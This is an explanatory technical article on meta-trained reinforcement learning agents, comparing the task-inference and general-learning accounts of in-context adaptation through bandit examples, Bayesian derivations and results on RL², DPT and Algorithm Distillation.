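# Task inference versus general learning in meta-trained reinforcement learning agents

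## What are meta-trained reinforcement learning agents, and what is disputed about them?

A meta-trained reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that has practised on many related tasks and can then improve at a new one without further changes to its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. For example, it might practise on thousands of small gambling problems, each with its own odds. On a new problem it plays more or less at random at first, then comes to favour the option that pays more, although only its memory of recent plays has changed. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), research on these agents dates back to two papers from 2016, and Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) later coined the name now in common use, in-context reinforcement learning, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*.

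Researchers disagree about what the network has learned. One view is that it only identifies which training problem, or close variant of one, it is facing and then acts accordingly. The other is that it has acquired a general learning procedure that would also work on problems unlike any in its training.

### Tasks, policies and memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. A task is one environment with its own dynamics and rewards. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) formalises a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities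 of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a distribution over starting states.

The two-armed bandit is about the simplest interesting case. It is a slot machine with two levers, or arms, each of which pays out 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and it has no state to observe. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) included a version in which one arm, chosen at random, pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The task distribution, which is the probability distribution that training tasks are drawn from, then contains two tasks, each with probability one half.

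A policy without memory averages 0.5 per pull across the two tasks, whatever fixed mixture of left and right it uses. For example, always pulling left earns 0.9 per pull in one task and 0.1 in the other. A policy that depends on history (the full record of earlier actions and rewards) can get close to 0.9 per pull, because a few pulls reveal which arm is good.

### Two nested loops

Beck and colleagues describe learning such a policy as two nested loops. The outer loop is slow and changes the network's weights. It draws a task from the distribution, lets the agent play it from beginning to end, and then adjusts the weights to increase the reward the agent earns. Repeating this over a great many tasks is called meta-training. The inner loop is fast and runs within a single task. Each action and reward changes the network's memory, which in turn affects the next action. When meta-training ends,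 the outer loop stops but the inner loop continues, and the improvement it produces is called in-context adaptation.

In its simplest form the outer loop looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \mid \pi_\theta, m\right]\right]$

where $m$ is a task drawn from the distribution $p$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the weights define, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps the agent spends in one task. The sum runs over the whole stay in the task, and that is what makes exploration worth learning. A pull that earns nothing but shows which arm is good pays for itself over the remaining pulls. Some versions leave the first few episodes out of the sum, and Beck and colleagues note that this free period encourages riskier exploration.

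### Four training set-ups

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the field its template. The method uses a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It outputs a probability for each action and an updated hidden state. The procedure keeps the hidden state between episodes of the same task and clears it when a new task begins. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (trust region policy optimization) that maximises discounted reward over all the episodes of a task. For a bandit the state input is constant, so the network has to rely on its past pulls and their rewards.

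Duan and colleagues tested this on bandits whose payoff rates they drew uniformly between 0 and 1. With five arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned an average total reward of 78.7. Random play earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is Bayes-optimal for bandits with an unlimited, discounted future, earned 78.3. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same network caught up when they trained it to copy the Gittins index's choices, so the shortfall came from the outer loop's optimisation, not from a limit on what the network could represent.

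Wang and colleagues developed nearly the same design in parallel. Their bandit agent, also a recurrent network, received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. They trained it for 20,000 rounds of 100 pulls, each round on a new two-armed bandit, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 more rounds. It incurred less regret (reward lost compared with always pulling the better arm) than two standard bandit algorithms, and somewhat more than the Gittins index. These results come from the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they reflect the method's potential more than its typical performance. In a control without the reward input, performance dropped to chance, so the agent's adaptation depends on the rewards it sees.

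The two more recent methods replace trial and error in the outer loop with supervised prediction. Both use a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which reads a long context instead of compressing the past into a hidden state.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT. Each training example contains a record of interactions with some task, a state in which the agent must now act, and a label giving the optimal action there. The record can come from any source, including random play, but the label comes from someone who knows the task. For our bandit, an example might consist of three pulls with their payouts and the label "left". The transformer outputs a probability for each action, and its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability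 it gave to the label. At test time the record starts empty and the weights stay fixed. The model repeatedly samples an action from its own output and adds the result to the record. Lee and colleagues prove that under some conditions this amounts to posterior sampling, which means drawing a task at random according to how probable each task is given the record, then acting optimally for that task. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that DPTs trained in practice violate a condition that any exact posterior sampler of that kind must meet.

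Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues first ran a conventional learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved all its actions, from the clumsy early ones to the skilled late ones. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. For bandits, the source algorithm was a classic one that pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The transformer's context has to be long enough to show the source algorithm improving. Laskin and colleagues argue that a model can predict the later actions accurately only if it infers both the source's current policy and the next improvement on it, and that it therefore learns a "policy improvement operator".

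| Method | What the network receives | What it puts out | Training signal | Who gathers the training experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | State, last action, last reward, end-of-episode flag, hidden state | Next action | Total reward over a task | The network itself |
| Wang and colleagues (bandits) | Last action, last reward, pull number, hidden state | Next action | Total reward over a task | The network itself |
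| DPT | Record of interactions and a query state | Optimal action | Match with the labelled optimal action | Any behaviour, even random |
| AD | Another algorithm's learning history so far | That algorithm's next action | Match with the action it took | The source algorithm |

In the first two rows, reward is both an input and the training objective, whereas in DPT and AD it is only an input.

### Prior and posterior

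Much of the dispute runs in the language of Bayesian probability, and the bandit with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 is enough to introduce it. Before the first pull, "left is good" and "right is good" each have probability 0.5. Probabilities over the possible tasks before any observation are the prior. Suppose the agent pulls left and wins. A win was nine times as likely if left is the good arm, so Bayes' rule gives

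$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$

as the new probability that left is good. Probabilities after the observations are the posterior. A second win on the left raises it to about 0.99; a loss instead would have brought it back to 0.5.

A meta-trained network gets its prior implicitly, from how often it meets each task in training. Duan and colleagues describe the training distribution as the prior they want to distill into the agent. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that networks with memory, when trained this way, come to behave as if they performed Bayesian updates, although nobody programs the updates in. This is a form of amortized inference, in which the heavy computation happens during training and a single forward pass then approximates the result of the update.

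### The two accounts

According to the task-inference account, the Bayesian picture describes everything the agent does. In the example, the agent would need to track only one number, the odds that left is good. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, describe the problem of learning to solve a task as "one of probabilistically inferring the task identity given ...". They show that an optimal agent needs only the current state and its posterior over tasks to choose an action.

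On the general-learning account, the agent runs a procedure that would also improve its behaviour on tasks outside the training distribution. For a bandit task, this could be as simple as tracking each arm's payouts and shifting towards the arm with the better record. Wang and colleagues write that the procedure inside their trained network "is itself a full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm", which explores in its own way and can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it.

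The people quoted here hold more moderate views than the two labels suggest. Humplik and colleagues were describing an ideal agent and designing a better one, and they did not claim that trained networks can do nothing beyond recognition. Wang and colleagues call their learned algorithm "prior-dependent" and expect it to work on the training distribution or slight modifications of it. Duan and colleagues describe both a learned "fast" algorithm and an agent that must act on its belief about which task it is in. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines the two descriptions, calling a successfully trained RL² network a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy.

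They are compatible because inference over a wide enough set of possibilities becomes hard to distinguish from learning. The 0.9 and 0.1 example had only two possible pairs of payoff rates. If the prior is instead uniform over every pair, Bayesian inference estimates each arm's rate as (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which amounts to keeping a tally of wins and pulls. The disagreement is therefore about how wide a range of tasks the trained network can handle, and whether that range extends beyond the tasks it was trained on.

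The term "task inference" also has two meanings. Beck and colleagues use "task inference methods" for designs that explicitly build in an estimate of the task, as Humplik and colleagues' agent does with a separate module. They class RL² among the "black box" methods, which have no such part. The task-inference account is a claim about what a trained network does, so it can be true of a black-box network.

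### Why a rising reward curve fits both

The usual evidence that an agent has learned to learn is that its reward rises over time within one task while its weights are frozen, which shows that it is adapting. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this in-context improvement. It also meets the textbook definition of learning that Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) adopt in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, which says that an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. The task-inference and general-learning accounts both predict this rise, and in the bandit one can check how closely their predictions agree.

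Suppose one agent follows the odds rule. It assumes that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, updates the odds after each pull, and chooses the arm more likely to be the better one. A second agent follows the tally rule, which estimates each arm's reward rate by the formula above and chooses the arm with the higher estimate. Both flip a coin when there is a tie. On the training bandits, the two rules give the same choice on each of the first four pulls, whatever the earlier results. The agents' average rewards on those pulls are therefore identical (0.50, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.88), and this part of the curve can't show which rule an agent follows.

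The two rules behave differently on a bandit that training never included, with a left arm that pays 0.3 and a right arm that pays 0.1. The odds rule counts every loss on one arm as evidence for the other, so it keeps switching. In the long run it pulls the left arm only two thirds of the time and earns about 0.23 per pull. The tally rule usually settles on the left arm and earns 0.3. A test that distinguishes the accounts must use tasks like this one, from outside the training distribution, or examine the inside of the network.

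### Why the answer bears on goal-seeking

The RL² recipe requires only a network with memory, a family of related tasks, reward among the inputs and a standard training algorithm, and many systems meet those conditions without anyone setting out to meta-train them. Ortega and colleagues even discuss meta-learned solutions that emerge spontaneously from online training on a single task. The recipe has also been applied to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, such as Mastermind and Maze, with the aim of producing a general-purpose in-context learner.

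If this kind of training instils a general procedure for learning which actions are rewarded and repeating them, then ordinary reinforcement learning may produce agents that keep pursuing some outcome in situations they weren't trained on. An agent that only recognises tasks would instead do whatever suited the most similar training task, as the odds rule does, so it would appear to pursue reward only in situations that resemble its training. In either case, it would take a further argument to show that an agent that learns from reward also has reward as its goal.

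## Why does meta-training favour inference about which task is at hand?

Meta-training optimises an agent's average reward over many tasks without telling it which task it is in. It follows that the optimal policy acts on a Bayesian posterior over tasks, with the training distribution as its prior. Ortega and colleagues worked through this argument for both prediction and action, and it is the main theoretical support for the task-inference account. The argument describes the optimum of the training objective, which a real network may not reach.

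### One problem with a hidden task

Suppose a bandit task $m$ comes from the distribution $p$ and lasts $T$ pulls, and write $h_t$ for the history before pull $t$. In task $m$, the probability of a complete history $h$ is a product of the agent's choices and the task's responses:

$P(h \mid m) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(r_t \mid m, a_t)$

Training averages over tasks, so it weights this product by $p(m)$ and adds up the results. The agent's choices depend only on the history, so the $\pi$ factors are the same in every task and come outside the sum:

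$P(h) = \left[\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right] \left[\sum_m p(m) \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid m, a_t)\right]$

The chain rule of probability turns the second bracket into a product of one-step probabilities:

$P(r_t \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_m P(m \mid h_t)\, P(r_t \mid m, a_t)$

Here $P(m \mid h_t)$ is the posterior over tasks after the history $h_t$. For every policy, the average return over many tasks therefore equals the return in one larger environment, where the probability of each reward is its average across tasks, weighted by this posterior, so the same policy is best in both. If the tasks have states, the formulas include the next state along with the reward, and the argument is otherwise unchanged.

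The larger environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, meaning a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. As Humplik and colleagues set it up, the only hidden part is the identity of the task, which stays fixed from the first step to the last. The textbook solution, which *ContraBAR* (2023) gives for this setting, works backwards through every possible history:

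$V(h) = \max_a \sum_r P(r \mid h, a)\,\left[\,r + V(h, a, r)\,\right]$

$V(h)$ is the most reward an agent can expect from history $h$ onwards, and it is zero when no pulls remain. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal for $p$. The recursion depends on the history only through the posterior and the number of steps left. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to construct the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state also includes the posterior. A policy that depends only on this state can explore optimally.

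A small example shows how exploration follows from the recursion. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55, the right arm's probability varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across training tasks, and the agent has two pulls. Pulling left twice yields 1.10 on average. Pulling right first yields 0.50 on average. Half the time that pull wins, which raises the right arm's expected probability to 2/3, and the agent pulls it again. Otherwise the agent switches to the left arm, which yields 0.55 on average. The expected total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls the right arm first, even though the left arm has the higher expected reward on that pull.

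### The same argument for prediction

Ortega and colleagues start from an easier problem, in which the network only has to predict a sequence, such as the flips of a coin with unknown bias. Training draws a coin $m$, generates a sequence $x$ and charges the network the log loss, $-\log q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability the network gave to that sequence. The average loss is

$\sum_m p(m) \sum_x P(x \mid m)\,[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x P(x) \log q(x)$

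with $P(x) = \sum_m p(m) P(x \mid m)$. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between $P$ and $q$, and it is smallest when $q = P$. If the network predicts one flip at a time, matching $P$ means giving the posterior predictive distribution, which averages each coin's prediction weighted by that coin's posterior probability. Binz and colleagues trace this optimality result to a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975.

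Suppose training generates 6,000 sequences from coins whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1. About 3,000 of them start with heads, and about 2,000 of those have heads again on the second flip. After seeing one head, a network minimises its average log loss by predicting heads with probability 2/3. The loss is then 0.637, compared with 0.693 for predicting 1/2 and 0.838 for predicting 0.9. Bayes' rule also gives 2/3, although training did not compute a posterior. The two agree because training sequences that share a beginning come from different coins in the posterior proportions, so a network that learns how often heads comes next also learns the Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues call such samples Bayes-filtered.

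The prior matters most when data are scarce. Binz and colleagues give the example of a biologist who measures three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Across all species, mean lengths follow a normal distribution centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. The three insects average 14.3 cm, but the Bayesian prediction for the next one is about 13.8 cm, because species that large are uncommon. A network trained on sequences from many species would learn to shift its predictions towards 10 cm in the same way.

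The Bayesian predictor also has a performance guarantee, which depends on the prior. $P(x)$ is a sum that includes the term $p(m^*)P(x \mid m^*)$ for the true task $m^*$, so it is at least as large as that term. The predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given the true task from the start by at most $\log(1/p(m^*))$. For a task that made up one thousandth of the training distribution, this bound is about 6.9 for the whole sequence, so the average excess loss per step shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. For a task with zero prior probability, the bound is infinite.

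### Amortization and the counts in memory

For some priors the posterior takes a simple form. One is the uniform prior, or Beta(1,1) distribution, over an arm's payoff rate $\theta$, which produced the tally rule. A Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution has density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $\theta$ after a win and by $1-\theta$ after a loss, so a win adds one to $\alpha$ and a loss adds one to $\beta$.

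| Pull | Result | Posterior | Expected payoff rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
| 1 | Win | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Win | Beta(3,1) | 0.75 |
| 3 | Loss | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 |
| 4 | Win | Beta(4,2) | 0.67 |

Any other order of three wins and one loss also ends at Beta(4,2). The two counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the future. Ten pulls can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts.

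For most task distributions, exact inference would have to sum over every possible task at every step. Amortization avoids this sum by training the network to map the latest observation and its old memory to a prediction and a new memory. Binz and colleagues contrast this with standard variational inference, an approximation method that must rerun an optimisation for each new observation. They add that meta-training needs only samples from the tasks, so it works even when nobody can write down a prior or a formula for the probability of the data.

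At the optimum, the memory has to hold a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues checked this on coin flips with 20 LSTM cells (a standard type of recurrent unit), trained on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-flip sequences. They projected the memory states onto their two main directions of variation. The result closely resembled the lattice that theory predicts, in which each node is a pair of counts, so heads-then-tails leads to the same node as tails-then-heads. The objective doesn't force the network to find this smallest possible set of states, and Ortega and colleagues note that in practice it often doesn't. Networks with different random starting weights can make the same predictions through different internal mechanisms.

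### What the DPT objective converges to

The decision-pretrained transformer brings the log-loss argument to action, because its training labels are optimal actions. At the optimum it gives each action the probability

$\sum_m P(m \mid D)\,\pi^*_m(a \mid s)$

where $D$ is the record of interactions, $s$ the current state and $\pi^*_m$ the optimal policy for task $m$. In a bandit this is the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best arm.

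Suppose two arms have independent, uniform win rates, and the record so far is a single winning pull on the left. The left arm's rate then has density $2\theta$, and the right arm's rate falls below any given $\theta$ with probability $\theta$, so the probability that left is the better arm is $\int_0^1 2\theta \cdot \theta \, d\theta = 2/3$. Two thirds of the training examples with that record carry the label "left", and the transformer learns to output 2/3 for left. If the agent samples its action from this output, it pulls left two thirds of the time. This matches posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a pair of rates from the posterior and pulls the arm with the higher rate.

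Lee and colleagues prove the general version, but for tasks with several steps their theorem covers a modified DPT. Posterior sampling draws one task per episode and follows that task's optimal policy throughout. An agent that drew a new task at every step might head towards one possible goal in a dark room and then turn back towards another. To prevent this, the modified DPT also takes as input the states it has visited and the actions it has taken in the current episode. Those actions are evidence about which task the agent "drew" at the start, because that task's optimal policy would take them. The proof is by induction. The first action has the same distribution in both procedures, and if the first $h-1$ steps match, the posterior over the drawn task matches too, and so does step $h$. The modification makes no difference in bandits. In multi-step tasks, Lee and colleagues ran the unmodified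 DPT, which they describe as a convenient approximation.

The theorem also requires that the actions in the training records depend only on what came earlier in the record, not on private knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues call such records compliant. Random play qualifies, and so does the output of an ordinary learning algorithm. An expert's play doesn't, because the expert's choices would reveal the best arm. Compliant records with the same coverage lead to the same trained model, however poor the play. When Lee and colleagues trained a second model on records biased towards the optimal arm, it behaved more like a cautious algorithm that avoids poorly tested arms than like posterior sampling.

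The prior that DPT learns can make it outperform the algorithm that collected its training data. In one experiment, every task had ten arms whose average payoffs all depended on the same two hidden numbers. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT still explored almost as efficiently as an algorithm that knew the structure in advance, as if it used each pull to learn about all ten arms. Posterior inference over this family of tasks should produce this behaviour, and the gain in efficiency comes entirely from what the training tasks have in common.

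### Posterior sampling versus Bayes-optimal exploration

RL² and DPT therefore have different optima on the same task distribution. An optimal RL² network explores according to how much the information is worth over the remaining pulls, while an optimal DPT model picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, regardless of how many pulls are left. After one winning pull on the left arm, with one pull to go, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls left, for an expected reward of 0.667. Posterior sampling pulls right a third of the time, for an expected reward of 0.611.

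In the earlier example with a known arm at 0.55 and two pulls, posterior sampling earns about 1.074 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent earns 1.108, and an agent that never explored would earn 1.10. Posterior sampling does worse than both because it still explores on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns.

Posterior sampling can also explore too little. Suppose exactly one of ten levers always pays 1, the other nine never pay, and an eleventh pays nothing but shows the winner's number. Over 20 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the eleventh lever once and earns 19. That lever is never the optimal action, so it never appears as a training label and posterior sampling never pulls it. Posterior sampling tries the other levers one at a time and, on average, finds the winner after 5.5 pulls and earns 15.5. A DPT could use the winner's number if it were already in its record,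 but it wouldn't pull the eleventh lever to get it.

Ortega and colleagues draw the same distinction between posterior sampling and Bayes-optimal behaviour. Their method for training a posterior-sampling agent, published four years before DPT, also uses an expert's actions. They describe the resulting agent as optimal under log loss but not Bayes-optimal, and note that a Bayes-optimal policy is far harder to learn because nobody can supply the right action as a label. To learn such a policy, they train a network to estimate the future reward of each action, choosing actions at random at first and gradually favouring those with higher estimates. Posterior sampling earns less reward than a Bayes-optimal policy but is simpler to train. For finite tasks, Lee and colleagues show that its total regret is bounded by a quantity that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound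 on average regret per episode shrinks over long runs.

### Guarantees for finite data and real transformers

The theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced that assumption with error bounds. In their framework, the labels come from an expert that may have more information than the learner, so the learner can imitate only the expert's average behaviour given what the learner has seen. DPT's expert has access to the task and acts optimally, and averaging its actions over the posterior gives Thompson sampling. In Algorithm Distillation, the expert is the source algorithm, which has no information beyond the learner's, so the learner's target is the algorithm itself.

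Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference in expected total reward between the trained model and its target is at most

$c\,T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right)$

where $n$ is the number of recorded histories, $T$ their length and $c$ a constant. $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the model class, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best model in that class falls short of the target. $\mathcal{R}$ measures how differently the target and the gatherer of the records behave. In Algorithm Distillation they are the same algorithm and $\mathcal{R}$ is 1. If random play on two arms gathered the records and the target made one definite choice at every pull, $\mathcal{R}$ would be $2^T$, which is already 1,024 for ten pulls. Better records can therefore reduce the amount of data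 DPT needs, although they don't change what it converges to.

Lin and colleagues also construct weights that make a transformer closely approximate Thompson sampling or LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm for bandits with linear payoffs, using a number of layers that grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. For UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for tasks with finitely many states, $2H + 8$ layers are enough, where $H$ is the length of an episode. These results show that suitable weights exist, but the regret bounds that follow from them also assume that training finds the best-fitting model in the class, and they require an enormous amount of data. With LinUCB as the source, the bound on $\log \mathcal{N}$ grows like $T^{3.5}$. Ignoring constants and every factor except $T$ and $n$, the imitation error drops below LinUCB's own regret only when $n$ exceeds about $T^{6.5}$, or $10^{13}$ histories for 100 pulls.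 Lee and colleagues trained their basic bandit model on 100,000 examples. Such bounds are often loose, so they don't explain why training works at that scale.

Algorithm Distillation is an exception to this section's general argument, because the behaviour its objective favours depends on the source algorithm. LinUCB, for example, contains no prior over the training tasks, so a transformer that imitated it perfectly would run a general learning rule rather than infer which training task it faced.

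### What the theory takes for granted

The results above rest on several idealisations:

- Training reaches the global optimum. Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it, although they report that similar procedures often come close in practice.
- The network has enough capacity. It must be able to represent the optimal policy, and its memory must be large enough for the sufficient statistic. When histories have no shared structure to exploit, the number it must tell apart grows exponentially with their length.
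- The supply of training tasks is unlimited. If training reuses a fixed set of ten bandits, the prior in the derivation is an even split over those ten, and the best policy for them may be a poor one for the family they came from.
- Test tasks come from the training distribution. Lee and colleagues relax this slightly. Their regret bound for DPT is multiplied by a constant $\mathcal{C}$ if no task is more than $\mathcal{C}$ times as common in testing as in training. For a task that training left out, no finite $\mathcal{C}$ exists.
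- In reward-trained agents, the policy has stopped improving. The agent's own choices determine which histories it sees, so the neat correspondence between samples and posterior holds only for whatever policy it currently follows.

The blog post *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* argues that Ortega and colleagues explain how Bayesian behaviour arises in predictors but not exactly how it arises in agents that learn from reward. The post describes a failed attempt to extend the log-loss proof to policy gradients, the family of methods behind RL². The proof relies on concavity, which is lost when the log-likelihood is weighted by the value of each action. This doesn't affect the POMDP derivation, which identifies the best policy without any claim about how training finds it. But the argument for reward-trained agents lacks the direct link between fitting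 the data and becoming Bayesian that exists for predictors.

### Histories that training never produces

Even if a network met all these conditions, the training objective would leave its behaviour on some histories undetermined. Each history contributes to the objective in proportion to its probability. A history with probability zero contributes nothing, so two optimal networks can respond to it in opposite ways. If every training reward was 0 or 1, for example, the objective does not constrain what the network does after a reward of 5. The same is true of histories longer than any in training, where, as Ortega and colleagues point out, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

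Very rare histories are nearly as unconstrained. Suppose training uses coins with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6. A sequence of 20 flips comes up all heads about five times in a million, and the Bayesian predictor then puts the probability of another head at 0.57, since no coin in its prior goes above 0.6. A network that matches this predictor everywhere else but answers 0.95 after such a run has an average loss less than four millionths higher, so training does almost nothing to correct the answer. Yet the difference matters a great deal if the network is tested on a coin that nearly always lands heads.

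Ordinary bandit training also leaves some situations unpractised. The two-armed bandit agent of Wang and colleagues made two million decisions in training, but it could face more than four million situations, even if it tracks only the number of wins and losses on each arm. Its behaviour in the rest depends on how its architecture and optimiser generalise from the situations it saw. The resulting pattern could be a posterior over the training tasks or a broader rule that gives the same answers on common histories, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Ortega and colleagues list generalisation outside the training distribution among the open problems, and say they know of no adequate formalism for describing the structure of a class of tasks.

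## What separates recognising a known task from learning a new one?

A learner can be both Bayesian and general, like the tally rule. The task-inference and general-learning accounts therefore differ on which tasks a trained network's implicit prior covers and what the network does on tasks outside it.

### Narrow and broad priors

Every learner needs some prior assumptions. Binz and colleagues cite Wolpert's result that no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems, so a learner that does well on some problems must do worse on others. A general learner is one whose assumptions hold for many tasks.

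The same training set can fit a narrow prior and a broad one. Suppose a researcher draws ten bandits with uniformly random payoff rates and trains a network on only those ten. The memorizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers just the ten, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole family they came from. The memorizing predictor has lower training loss, but only the generalizing predictor is suited to an eleventh bandit.

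A prior can also be mostly narrow with a little breadth. Take the two training tasks from before, in which one arm pays 0.9 and the other 0.1, and give them 99% of the prior between them. The remaining 1% goes to bandits with any rates at all. Now suppose the agent has pulled left 30 times and won 18. Compare the probability of that sequence if the left rate is unknown and uniform with its probability if the rate is 0.9:

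$\frac{1}{31\binom{30}{18}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-10} \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.9^{18} \times 0.1^{12} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13}$

The results of the thirty pulls are about 2,500 times more likely under the broad family than under "left pays 0.9". The prior weights were 0.01 for the broad family and 0.495 for "left pays 0.9", so the posterior odds are about 50 to 1 in favour of the broad family. Thirty pulls are therefore enough for this agent to infer that it faces neither training task.

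On the training tasks, the extra 1% raises the predictor's log loss over a whole sequence by at most $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. Training therefore hardly penalises that much breadth, but it doesn't reward it either. A small difference in what the network learns in training can determine how it behaves on an unfamiliar task.

### From memorization to learning across families

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, sort trained networks by how much they improve as they see more examples of a task, and by how far their performance carries over to unseen tasks. They worked with image classification, but their categories also suit bandits if one splits the most general category in two:

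- Memorization means performing well on the training tasks from the first step, with no improvement afterwards. It works only if something visible gives the task away or one behaviour suits every task. If each slot machine had its own colour, a network could store the better arm for each colour. Without such a cue it can't memorize the two swapped bandits, because a policy without memory averages 0.5 on them.
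- Task identification means improving within a task, but only on the training tasks or very similar ones. The odds rule does this.
- Learning within a family means improving on unseen tasks that share the structure of the training tasks. For bandits with fixed rates, the tally rule usually manages it.
- Learning across families means improving on tasks with a different structure, such as bandits whose rates drift over time, or mazes. The tally rule copes badly with drift because it gives an old win the same weight as a recent one.

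Kirsch and colleagues have one further category, zero-shot generalisation, where a network does well on unseen tasks before it has seen any examples from them. It does this without learning within the task.

### The wrong arm, for ever

Suppose an agent that is Bayes-optimal for the two training tasks is tested on a new one. The training tasks are equally likely, and their expected rewards for left and right are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). In the test task, left has an expected reward of 0.6 and right has 0.8.

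The agent's posterior depends on a single integer $L$, which starts at zero. A win on the left or a loss on the right multiplies the odds that left is the good arm by 9 and adds 1 to $L$. A loss on the left or a win on the right divides the odds by 9 and subtracts 1 from $L$. The odds are therefore $9^L$ to 1, and $L$ is the log-odds in units of $\ln 9$. The agent pulls left when $L$ is positive, right when it is negative, and picks an arm at random when it is zero.

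Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proved that the greedy policy, which always pulls the arm that currently seems better, is optimal whenever the agent knows the two payoff distributions but not which arm has which. When the payoff rates are 0.9 and 0.1, for example, a win on the left carries the same information as a loss on the right, so both arms are equally informative and the agent gains nothing by pulling the one that seems worse. Other pairs of tasks can require deliberate exploration. Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, worked out exactly when the greedy choice is optimal for a prior on two tasks.

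On the test task, $L$ performs a random walk with these probabilities:

| Value of $L$ | Arm pulled | Chance that $L$ rises | Chance that $L$ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Left | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Zero | Either, by coin flip | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Below zero | Right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At zero, the chance of rising is 0.4, which is half of 0.6 (a left win) plus half of 0.2 (a right loss). On either side, the walk tends to move further from zero, so the arm the agent currently favours tends to look better and better.

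Let $r$ be the probability that a walk at $L = 1$ ever returns to zero. It either falls at once, or rises to 2 and must then come down two steps, so

$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one applies because the walk drifts upwards, so the walk stays above zero forever with probability 1/3. Below zero, the equation is $r = 0.2 + 0.8\,r^2$. Its smaller solution is 1/4, so the walk stays below zero forever with probability 3/4.

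Each time the agent is at zero, it therefore leaves for good on the left side with probability 0.4 × 1/3 = 2/15 and on the right side with probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 9/20. Otherwise it comes back to zero and the same probabilities apply again. The probability that it finally settles on the left arm, which is the worse one, is

$\frac{2/15}{2/15 + 9/20} = \frac{8}{35} \approx 0.229$

In those runs the agent loses 0.2 per pull indefinitely. Averaged over all runs, the loss is about 0.046 per pull.

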